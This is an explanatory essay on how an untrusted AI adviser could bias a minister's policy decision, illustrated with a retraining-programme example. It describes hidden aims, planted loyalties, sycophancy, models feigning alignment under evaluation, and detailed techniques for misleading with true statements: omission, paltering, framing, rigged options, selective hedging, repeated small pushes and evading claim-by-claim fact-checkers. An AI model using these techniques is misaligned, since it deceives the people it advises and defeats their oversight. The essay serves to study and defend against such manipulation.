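# Manipulation risk when untrusted AI models advise on strategy and policy

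## What is an untrusted AI adviser, and why ask one about strategy or policy?

An untrusted AI adviser is an AI model that people consult before making a decision, although nobody has shown that its aims match theirs. The model may be well behaved, but its users cannot tell. A trusted model is one that its users have good reason to think is not working against them. Trusted models are usually less capable, which is why people still want help from untrusted ones. Both terms come from AI control, a branch of safety research that studies how to get useful work out of a model while assuming it might be trying to subvert the people it works for.

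An adviser, human or machine, informs or recommends, while the decision-maker is the person or body that receives the advice and chooses what to do. An AI agent with access to a bank account can move money itself, but an AI adviser only produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well that person can judge the text.

Suppose a minister must decide whether to extend a retraining programme for laid-off workers to the whole country. Ten districts have piloted it, each with its own evaluation. Six evaluations found that participants were more likely to be in work a year later than similar non-participants, and four found no gain. The evaluations differ in size and method, the districts differ in their local economies, and the evaluations together run to several hundred pages. The minister has a week and will not read them. An AI model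 can read them in minutes, so the minister's office asks it for a two-page brief that ends in a recommendation. The model is the adviser, the minister is the decision-maker, and the options listed in the brief (extend the programme, extend it to some regions, run longer trials, stop) are the choice set.

### Why this kind of advice is hard to check

If the office had asked for a program to calculate benefit payments, it could have run the program on cases with known answers. If it had asked for a mathematical proof, it could have used software that checks each step, regardless of who wrote the proof. Tests can miss flaws in a program, so code is only relatively easy to check. But in both cases the user can learn a good deal about the work without trusting its author.

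The minister cannot do much of this. The government will take the decision once, so the minister has no series of similar decisions on which to score the adviser. Effects on employment will take two or three years to appear, and by then there may have been a recession or a change of minister. If the programme goes nationwide, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The pilots' comparison groups give some evidence of that, but a national scheme may not have the same effects as ten local ones.

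A recommendation also depends on values. "The programme works" could mean that more people found jobs, that they earned more, or that each job cost less than some other use of the money, and the ten evaluations may rank differently on each measure. To make a recommendation, an adviser has to choose which of these counts, and can do so without anyone noticing. A checkable question is one that proof, experiment, records or later events can settle with acceptable effort and expense. How many people the third pilot enrolled is checkable, but whether to extend the programme is not.

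Lukas Finnveden makes a similar distinction in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), between "understanding" the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) and "building" technology such as software or robots. He says that building typically gets better feedback from experience, is easier to model precisely with mathematics, is easier to divide into specialised parts, and attracts less political bias, though he grants exceptions to all four.

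He also argues that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. This matters for how models become biased, because a developer who trains a model on human approval faces roughly the same problem. In programming, a failed test can correct a rater who approved a bad answer. Policy advice often has no such check, so a slant that raters happen to like can survive training in the area where users are least able to spot it.

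### Why people ask anyway

Finnveden's case for such advice starts from the claim that people now make poor decisions. Political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs, so societies understand their situation less well than existing methods would allow. He thinks this is wasteful and dangerous. Almost nobody with power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so he regards most of the risk of either as "unforced errors". He writes that his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

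AI could help partly because models are easy to copy and researchers can control exactly what a model has and has not seen. Researchers can therefore repeat experiments on different ways of reaching a conclusion, which is hard to do with a human expert. Finnveden wants governments and AI companies to see this potential early, since their decisions may matter most. But he also wants independent evaluators to measure how truthful models are, and institutions with different political leanings to be able to verify claims about their reliability. His argument is about the value of trustworthy AI advice, so it does not support a government using AI advice without meeting these conditions.

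Some senior politicians already consult chatbots. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, reviews practice in those two countries and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the model loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three additions, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has described trying an AI tool on a pensions bill and being astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". In Britain, a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*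 produced seven fairly simple questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

Officials below ministerial rank use AI routinely. Redbox, the British government's in-house tool, could summarise documents and draft in the format of a Cabinet note. It had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, largely because commercial products had overtaken it. Switzerland has built its own tool, GovGPT, on an open model from Meta.

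Outsiders can't tell how far any of this has changed a decision. AlgorithmWatch describes one suggestive case, which it calls unprovable. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind the numbers and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Their answers included warnings that the method was crude and risky. If the formula did come from a chatbot, those warnings were dropped before the tariffs were announced.

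### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly over how much decision-making to leave to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine kills fewer people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and the same would hold for an AI that demonstrably cured diseases or averted disasters better than anyone else. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

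*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big labs who reached the same conclusion more pessimistically. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everyone dying.

The other side objects to handing society over to AI at all. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is a terrible sales pitch, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes the fullest argument in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, where he writes for himself. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems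 do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human, even a human with AI help. People would only slow such a company down, so its managers would have every reason to let the AI run it. If competition pushes every firm the same way, humans would lose their primacy over the economy without anyone having voted for it.

Amodei replied the same day, calling the view attributed to him absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed his reply in full. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of automating such tasks is mixed and, he thinks, much the same as his rivals'. He made an exception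 for research on making AI safe, where AI is a valuable tool but "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". That concern bears directly on advice from AI.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that Amodei's and Altman's stated positions are close; Altman too has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Some observers doubt the denials. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but thinks no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, other than not building them.

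Policy advice falls between Amodei's two categories. Writing a brief is a task, like writing software, but the result is a decision about how to govern. Everyone in the dispute would leave the final decision to the minister, but none of them has explained how much control the minister has when a model has selected the facts, arguments and options.

### Where a bias can come from

Bias here means a systematic pull in the advice toward one option. Four different things can cause it, and the minister may be unable to tell them apart.

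The most worrying reason for distrust is that the model may have a hidden aim of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attributes intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and makes no claim about minds. *AI Deception*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, distinguishes such behaviour from ordinary error and reports that researchers have already seen models hide their capabilities and appear aligned while under evaluation. An adviser with a hidden aim could still give excellent advice on every question unrelated to it. If the aim were to make public services dependent on AI, the adviser's work on fisheries might be faultless, but its brief on retraining might lean toward whichever version of the programme used the most automated tutoring.

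Someone can also plant a bias in a model deliberately. A developer, a rogue employee or a paying client could train it to favour a party, a company or a country only when the subject comes up, which makes the bias hard to find by testing. Finnveden suggests a law against paying others to make their AIs better disposed toward you. Other loyalties are open. In *AI in Government* (September 2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" with which the US Department of Government Efficiency meant to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They conclude that a tool in such hands serves its operators' agenda and cannot be an objective analyst. Everyone at least knows that agenda, so the retraining minister would be worse off with a model that secretly favoured one of the firms bidding to run the courses.

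Training can also leave a model with arbitrary biases that serve nobody. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small experiments, testers asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, and changed only the organisation to which they attributed it. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, because the model treated that attribution as implausible. Many people would do the opposite and give extra weight to an argument that had persuaded an opponent. Probably nobody designed this bias, but it could easily lead an AI adviser to give less weight to a pilot evaluation in which a trade union criticised a programme that unions generally like.

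Finally, a model's advice can be skewed by sycophancy, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes as a model adjusting its answers to the user's perspective, whether or not that perspective is correct. AlgorithmWatch had a model draft replies to two German politicians' offices, both asking what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports". The model told the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that the case for caution was. It claimed medium confidence both times, and each answer matched the office's own opinion. The two emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in the names, so it is unclear which difference changed the answer, and AlgorithmWatch notes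 that similar changes often had no such effect.

These problems need different remedies. Removing the minister's known opinions from the request should reduce sycophancy but would not affect a planted loyalty. Asking a second copy of the same model would probably not correct an arbitrary preference, because the copy would have the same one.

### What counts as manipulation

Which of these four count as manipulation depends on how the word is defined. In everyday use, it means influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to weigh. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition.

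El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation among AI outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. An output is rational persuasion if it works by "providing them with relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". It is manipulation if it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition is based on the text and its probable effect, and doesn't require a secret motive.

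Carroll and colleagues offer no single definition of manipulation, but they list four things one might depend on: whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether the system acts with intent in the thin sense above, whether the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and whether the influence does harm. They regard the third, covertness, as probably essential. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not.

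By 2026 some of the DeepMind group had moved toward that view. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) now say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and they reserve "manipulation" for deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) goes furthest, defining AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

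Now suppose an adviser with an undisclosed bias toward extension writes the minister a brief about the six pilots that found gains. The figures are right and the reasoning is sound, but the brief omits the other four pilots. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

| Definition | Is the six-pilot brief manipulation? |
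|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Unclear. It offers relevant facts and sound reasons, but they also list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion |
| Carroll and colleagues | Probably, since true statements can manipulate and the minister is unaware of the pull; less clearly if the definition also demands intent or harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues | It fails as rational persuasion because the goal is hidden, but counts as manipulation only if the omission deliberately circumvents the minister's reasoning |
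| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Yes |

The definitions disagree more sharply if the adviser secretly favours extension but reports all ten pilots fairly, and extension really is the better-supported option. This is rational persuasion under the 2024 DeepMind definition, but it may still be manipulation under a definition based on hidden objectives, even though the minister has everything needed to decide well. An arbitrary preference left by training raises the opposite problem. It may involve no objective to hide and no intent, so several of the definitions would not classify the advice as manipulation, yet the minister can end up just as badly misled.

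The definitions also differ in whether the minister can apply them. Nobody can detect a hidden objective just by reading a brief. A reader can look for false figures, bad inferences and appeals to fear, but the six-pilot brief contains none of these. Its only fault is that it omits four evaluations, and a minister who has not read the pile does not know they exist.

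## How can advice mislead without containing a false statement?

The six-pilot brief misleads the minister only by omission. An adviser also chooses the wording, the options and the criteria for judging them, decides which evidence to criticise and how confident to sound, and may get another chance to influence the minister when they return for more advice. Each of these can tilt a decision even when every sentence is true. Human officials and salespeople did all of this long before AI, and much of the best evidence comes from studies of people.

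### Leaving out evidence

Selective disclosure means reporting only true facts, chosen because they favour one conclusion. A variant of the minister's case, in which five of the ten evaluations favour the programme and five do not, illustrates how strong the effect can be. The minister starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1 that extending the programme is right. Each favourable evaluation should double those odds and each unfavourable one should halve them. If the evaluations are independent, someone who has read *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable ones should hold odds of 2^(*f* − *u*) to 1. After reading all ten, the minister is back at 50%, because the doublings and halvings cancel.

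Now suppose the adviser reports only five evaluations, four favourable and one unfavourable. The odds become 2³, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

| Evaluations in the brief | Odds for extension | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten (five for, five against) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two for, two against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Four for, one against | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Five for, none against | 32 to 1 | 97% |
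| One for, four against | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Including one unfavourable result lowers the minister's estimate by only eight percentage points compared with listing five successes, and it makes the brief look much fairer. An adviser with the opposite bias could use the same ten evaluations to lower the estimate to 3%.

The calculation holds only if the minister believes the reported evaluations are a fair sample. A reader who suspects selective reporting can give them less weight. Omission also matters less when the full evidence already leans one way. In the original case, with six favourable pilots and four unfavourable, a minister who read about all ten would put the probability at 80%, compared with 98% after reading the six-pilot brief. The conclusion is the same, but the brief removes most of the doubt that might have led the minister to order longer trials.

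Something similar has happened in medicine. Companies seeking approval for a new drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files show what the journals left out. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* describes 74 registered trials of twelve older drugs. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of these. According to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, only 11% of the negative trials were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict. For four newer drugs the figure was 47%. One of the four, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and a doctor searching the journals would have found only the two positive ones.

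Selective publication distorted the overall picture less than the toy calculation might suggest. For the newer drugs, the average benefit over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05. For the older drugs, the gap was 0.10. The FDA had also approved vilazodone after seeing all seven trials, so the published record exaggerated a real case for the drug. Turner and colleagues could measure the exaggeration only because a complete list of trials existed. The minister's office has an equivalent in its pile of evaluations, but nobody there has read them.

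### True answers to direct questions

The minister might try to guard against omission by asking whether any of the pilots failed. An adviser that never states a falsehood can still reply that participants in the northern district were more likely to be in work a year later, and that employers there have asked for more places. The minister takes this to mean that no pilot failed, though the adviser never said so.

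*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying, which requires a false statement, and from passive omission, in which someone fails to correct a mistaken belief. Its opening example is Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true.

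In the main experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. Each student asked about the buyer's plans. Depending on the condition, the buyer revealed the plan, lied about it, or said truthfully that the firm had only developed residential property before.

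| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. Paltering did not make the sellers suspicious, since they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before learning the truth. Once they learned the buyer's real plan, trust fell sharply in both deceived groups. The study was small and used a scripted buyer, but the effect on belief was large. It also appeared in a setting where people have good reason to be on guard, whereas someone consulting an adviser usually expects help.

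People also seem to feel less guilty about paltering than about lying. In an online experiment about selling a used car, 71% of participants chose to mislead the buyer when they could do it with a true statement, against 55% when they had to lie, although the lie gave a better chance of a sale. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. Other researchers have accused one co-author, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project that records who collected the data in papers she co-wrote, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data for the executive survey but not for any of the experiments; the fourth doesn't know whether she did for either. The land negotiation is therefore better evidence than the survey.

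### Describing the same facts differently

Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

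Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a general tendency to avoid risk when thinking about gains and to accept it when thinking about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so education does not obviously protect against it. But each person read only one version, so the experiment does not show how many would have noticed that the two were equivalent if they had seen them side by side.

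For the minister, a national programme is a gamble and longer trials are the cautious choice. An adviser could therefore encourage the gamble by describing the jobs that unemployed people will lose out on with each year of delay, or encourage caution by describing the gains the pilots have already secured. The adviser can also choose how to present the numbers. If the programme raises the share of participants in work from 50% to 55%, the adviser can truthfully write that it cuts joblessness among them by a tenth, or that just one participant in twenty gets work because of it.

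### Setting the options

The standard account of how to rig a set of options comes from *White House Years* (1979), the memoir of Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger writes that a typical government department, if a president forces it to present options, will offer "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". He adds that a totally ignorant decision-maker could satisfy the departments by always choosing Option Two, the middle one. Kissinger was not a neutral witness, because he had spent years fighting the State Department for control of foreign policy. In 1971 The Harvard Crimson's *The Compleat Henry Kissinger* had accused him of manipulating the options system himself, over Vietnam.

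An adviser using this trick on the retraining programme might write a brief with three options: close all ten pilots at once and dismiss the trainers; extend the programme nationwide, with a review after two years; or make retraining compulsory for every laid-off worker from next month. The adviser can cost each option accurately and describe its drawbacks in full. But the brief leaves out extending the programme to some regions and running longer trials, and a minister who picks the middle option will feel that they made a real choice.

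An adviser can also choose whether to present a minister with two separate decisions or one combined decision. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is better because it has a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined packages to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

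A government's decisions interact in the same way. A minister might receive one brief recommending that the retraining programme be extended and, a week later, another recommending cuts to grants for the colleges that would have to teach it. Each recommendation could look sensible alone, and the minister might never see them together.

### Choosing the measure

Even with all ten evaluations in the brief, someone has to combine them. Go back to the original split, and suppose that the six pilots that found gains were small, with 300 participants each and an average gain of 8 percentage points in employment. The four that found no gain had 1,500 participants each. The adviser can now choose between these headlines:

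- The programme worked in six districts out of ten.
- The average pilot raised employment by 4.8 percentage points.
- Across all 7,800 participants, employment rose by 1.8 percentage points.

There are several correct ways to combine the results of the course's pilots, and none is obviously the right one. Counting every participant equally sounds fairest, but it gives the four large pilots more weight, and if those took place in cities during a slump, the small ones may be a better guide to the rest of the country. The cost can also be reported in different ways. A course that costs €3,000 per participant and finds work for one extra person in twenty costs €60,000 per additional job. An adviser could try every method, keep whichever suits its conclusion and give a respectable reason for it, and the finished brief would not show that it had tried the others.

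Turner and colleagues also found this in the drug trials. The FDA judged each trial on its primary outcome, and some trials failed. The journal articles on those trials put other, statistically significant results first, which made the trials look successful. Readers of the FDA's files could see the switch because the files judged the trials on their primary outcomes. A similar switch by the minister's adviser would be harder to see, because nobody told the adviser in advance what would count as success.

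### Criticising one side and hedging the other

Every policy evaluation has weaknesses. Participants drop out, comparison groups don't quite match, or an outside event such as a factory opening affects the results. An adviser can mislead by accurately listing these faults in evaluations that contradict its recommendation and leaving them out when it describes evaluations that support it.

Suppose the evaluations again split evenly, but the brief now reports all ten, five on each side. The adviser's criticisms persuade the minister that each unfavourable evaluation is weak and should divide the odds by 1.2 instead of 2. Each favourable one still doubles the odds. Together, these give odds of 32 divided by 1.2⁵, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. That is higher than the 89% the adviser reached by hiding half the evaluations, and the adviser can now truthfully tell a minister who asks that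 nothing is missing.

An adviser can mislead by expressing more confidence in some findings than in others without good reason. The adviser writes that the northern pilot "shows" a gain, while the coastal pilot "was unable to establish" one, although the two studies are equally precise. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes a related habit, strategic vagueness, which uses phrases such as "some experts believe" or "many factors could be involved". These phrases leave the interpretation to the reader and make no claim that could turn out false. Because a hedge is almost impossible to refute, the adviser can attach one to every argument against extension and, if challenged, defend it as caution.

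Srivastav and colleagues looked for ten patterns of covert steering in publicly available models, including strategic vagueness, decoy options, selective framing and the suppression of alternatives. They wrote five prompts to elicit each pattern and tried them on three models. Each model produced at least one example of every pattern it was tested on. This shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Some of the printed examples are also crude enough that a minister would notice them, such as a small model writing "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when asked to compare two makes of car.

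### Small pushes, many times

An adviser that the minister consults often can have a large effect through small pushes. Suppose each consultation multiplies the odds by only 1.1. An undecided minister moves from 50% to about 52%, a change nobody would notice. After twenty consultations on the same question, the odds are 6.7 to 1, or 87%. This is an upper limit for pushes of that size, because it assumes that every push goes the same way and nothing corrects them in between.

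Long conversations, like those the German digital minister described, make it easy for a model to steer a decision repeatedly. In the retraining case, its answers might settle first how to organise the problem, then which criteria matter, and then which options to cost. By the time the minister asks for a recommendation, these answers may have left little to decide, even if the model weighs the remaining options fairly.

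Small pushes can also add up across people. If a thousand offices each consult the same model on a decision, and it raises the chance of a particular choice from 50% to 52%, about twenty decisions will change, and nobody could trace any one of them to the model. A thousand human advisers have biases too, but those biases differ, and some cancel out. Srivastav and colleagues likewise warn that tendencies that look harmless in isolation can accumulate at scale, though they did not measure how much.

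### Why checking each sentence does not help

Automated fact-checkers commonly split a text into single claims and compare each one with a source. Every brief described so far would pass this check, because each claim in it is true.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether evaluators can detect an account that misleads through the order of its events. They split summaries of novels and television episodes into events and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, the true account has a man turning violent before his partner leaves him. In the rearranged version, her evening out with somebody else comes first and seems to have provoked him. Various evaluators then scored the true and rearranged versions against the original source. A method that checks facts one by one did no better than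 chance at telling them apart, scoring 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The best evaluator, a model that read each text as a whole, scored 64.

The fact-checkers missed the false order of events, and their result is worse if that order counts as a falsehood. The models in the study are now old, and current ones would probably be better at judging a whole text. But a better model wouldn't fix the method of checking each fact separately, because the honest and dishonest versions contain the same facts. Zheng and colleagues improved on that method by about eight points by also checking the order of events. This would help if the adviser had implied that employment started rising after the programme began when it had started before, but it wouldn't reveal that the adviser had left out four evaluations.

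*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit on what such methods can do. They can check whether a claim follows from its premises, which is a matter of meaning, but not whether it misleads, which depends on what the reader infers from it. Within that limit, the methods can be excellent. One system that checks financial claims against companies' filed accounts accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92. The minister's office could usefully check every number in the brief this way, but a clean result would not be evidence that the advice is balanced.

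Fact-checkers can also check for selective use of evidence. The instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims for training and testing fact-checking systems, include a separate label for claims that are true but cherry-picked. To apply it, a checker has to look for evidence that the claim's author left out. For the retraining brief, that means going through the evaluations, which is the work the minister wanted to avoid.

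Developers have few tests for advice that misleads without false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for misleading output from language models. All 50 test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication, and none makes them its main subject. Shi and colleagues think this is because omission and distortion are hard to score. A test for omission must specify what the model should have mentioned, and a test for distortion must predict what a reader would infer. They also conjecture that a model deceiving on purpose may prefer true but misleading statements, since these are the hardest to detect and penalise. If a developer penalises false statements but doesn't test for misleading ones, a model with a hidden aim has a reason to mislead with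 true statements instead.

Even a checker who asks whom a text favours, rather than whether each fact is true, can be misled. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could word amendments to real US bills so that another model, assigned to identify which company benefited, often picked the wrong one. Larger checking models did better. The study used 2024 models, and its main checkers were also models, so it doesn't show what an experienced legislator would miss today. However, the checkers were looking for a hidden beneficiary and had a short list of candidates, advantages that a minister reading an ordinary brief lacks.

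### Where honest summarising ends

The minister asked for two pages because several hundred were too many, so leaving things out can't be wrong in itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, tells the people or systems labelling its data not to count an answer as deceptive merely because it is abbreviated or leaves out irrelevant details. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally leaves out important details which would significantly change its meaning. One of its examples is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census, which omits that the government would supply them.

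Both rules depend on judging what is relevant. A practical test for advice is whether a reader who trusts the summary reaches roughly the same conclusion as they would from the full material. The odds table shows that passing this test depends little on how much the adviser leaves out. A brief that reports two favourable and two unfavourable evaluations omits six of the ten, yet leaves the minister at 50%, the same as all ten would. The brief with four favourable and one unfavourable omits only five but misleads the minister, leaving them at 89%.

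The test has to cover choices as well as beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman's two groups had the same information about the disease but made opposite decisions. The test also has to account for what the reader already knows. Leaving out a recession is harmless if the minister lived through it, but could mislead a foreign government studying the same pilots.

Intent is a poor guide here, although the definition of a half-truth requires it, because an omission misinforms the minister equally whether or not it was deliberate. The cause may be mundane. In *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive*, published in Communications of the ACM, Peter Swimm, who used to work on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, points out that users of consumer products don't talk to a model directly. A layer of rules between them can withhold information for reasons unrelated to the question.

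The hardest problem is that honest advisers disagree. If ten careful analysts read all the evaluations, their estimates for extension might range from 40% to 60%, because some would give more weight to the large pilots and others to the recent ones. An adviser with a hidden preference could always write the brief that an analyst at 60% would have written. An honest person might have written any one of these briefs, so the bias would show only in a long series of them that all leaned the same way.

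## How much can a careful reader learn from a biased adviser?

A minister who suspects that a brief is selective can discount it. Economists have worked out how much such a reader can still learn from it, using models in which the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias, expects the adviser to exploit any trust, and updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. No real minister reasons this well, so real ministers will usually learn less from an adviser as shrewd as the one in the models.

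How much a careful reader can learn depends on what the adviser can do. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, separates the main models by whether the facts limit what the adviser can say and whether the adviser must decide how it will report before it sees the evidence.

### Claims nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who can say anything without penalty to a reader who can't verify any of it. Economists call this cheap talk. In the simplest version, the minister chooses what share of districts gets the retraining programme, from 0 to 1. The adviser knows the best share for the minister, ω, but the minister considers every value equally likely. The minister's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen share and ω, and the adviser's is the square of the gap between the chosen share and ω + *b*, where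 *b* is the adviser's bias. With *b* = 0.1, the adviser always wants a share ten percentage points higher than the one that is best for the minister.

The adviser cannot credibly report exact figures in this setting. If the minister believed them, an adviser who knew that the best share was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the minister learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would soon report 0.7, and so on. But the adviser wants the share to be only somewhat higher than is best, not as high as possible, so it can still credibly report rough categories.

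Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *t*. The minister picks the middle of the reported range, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". The adviser will keep to this dividing line only if it has no preference between the two words when it sees exactly *t*. Its favourite share, *t* + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the minister's two choices. Solving *t* + 0.1 = *t*/2 + 1/4 gives *t* = 0.3, so the minister chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who sees 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

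The bias still does damage. When the best share is 0.35, the minister would be better off with 0.15 than with 0.65, but the adviser says "high".

With more categories, the same condition must hold at every dividing line, and it makes each category 4*b* wider than the one below. *N* categories fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.1, that expression equals 0.4 with two categories and 1.2 with three, so two is the maximum.

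| Bias *b* | Most categories possible | Expected squared error that the advice removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

These are upper limits on what the minister can learn. As Wolitzky notes, there is always another stable outcome in which the minister ignores the advice and the adviser, knowing this, has no reason to make it informative. The adviser also loses from its bias being expected. The minister corrects for exaggeration on average, so with *b* = 0.1 the adviser gets no more districts overall, and its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting exactly.

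Language models reveal more than this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the adviser's role and told each the true value, its bias and the payoff rule. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative outcome the theory allows at that bias scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

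This openness does not come from a lack of ability. When the prompt stated how many categories the theory allows, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages. The researchers assigned the bias openly, so their result is weak evidence about a model with a hidden aim of its own.

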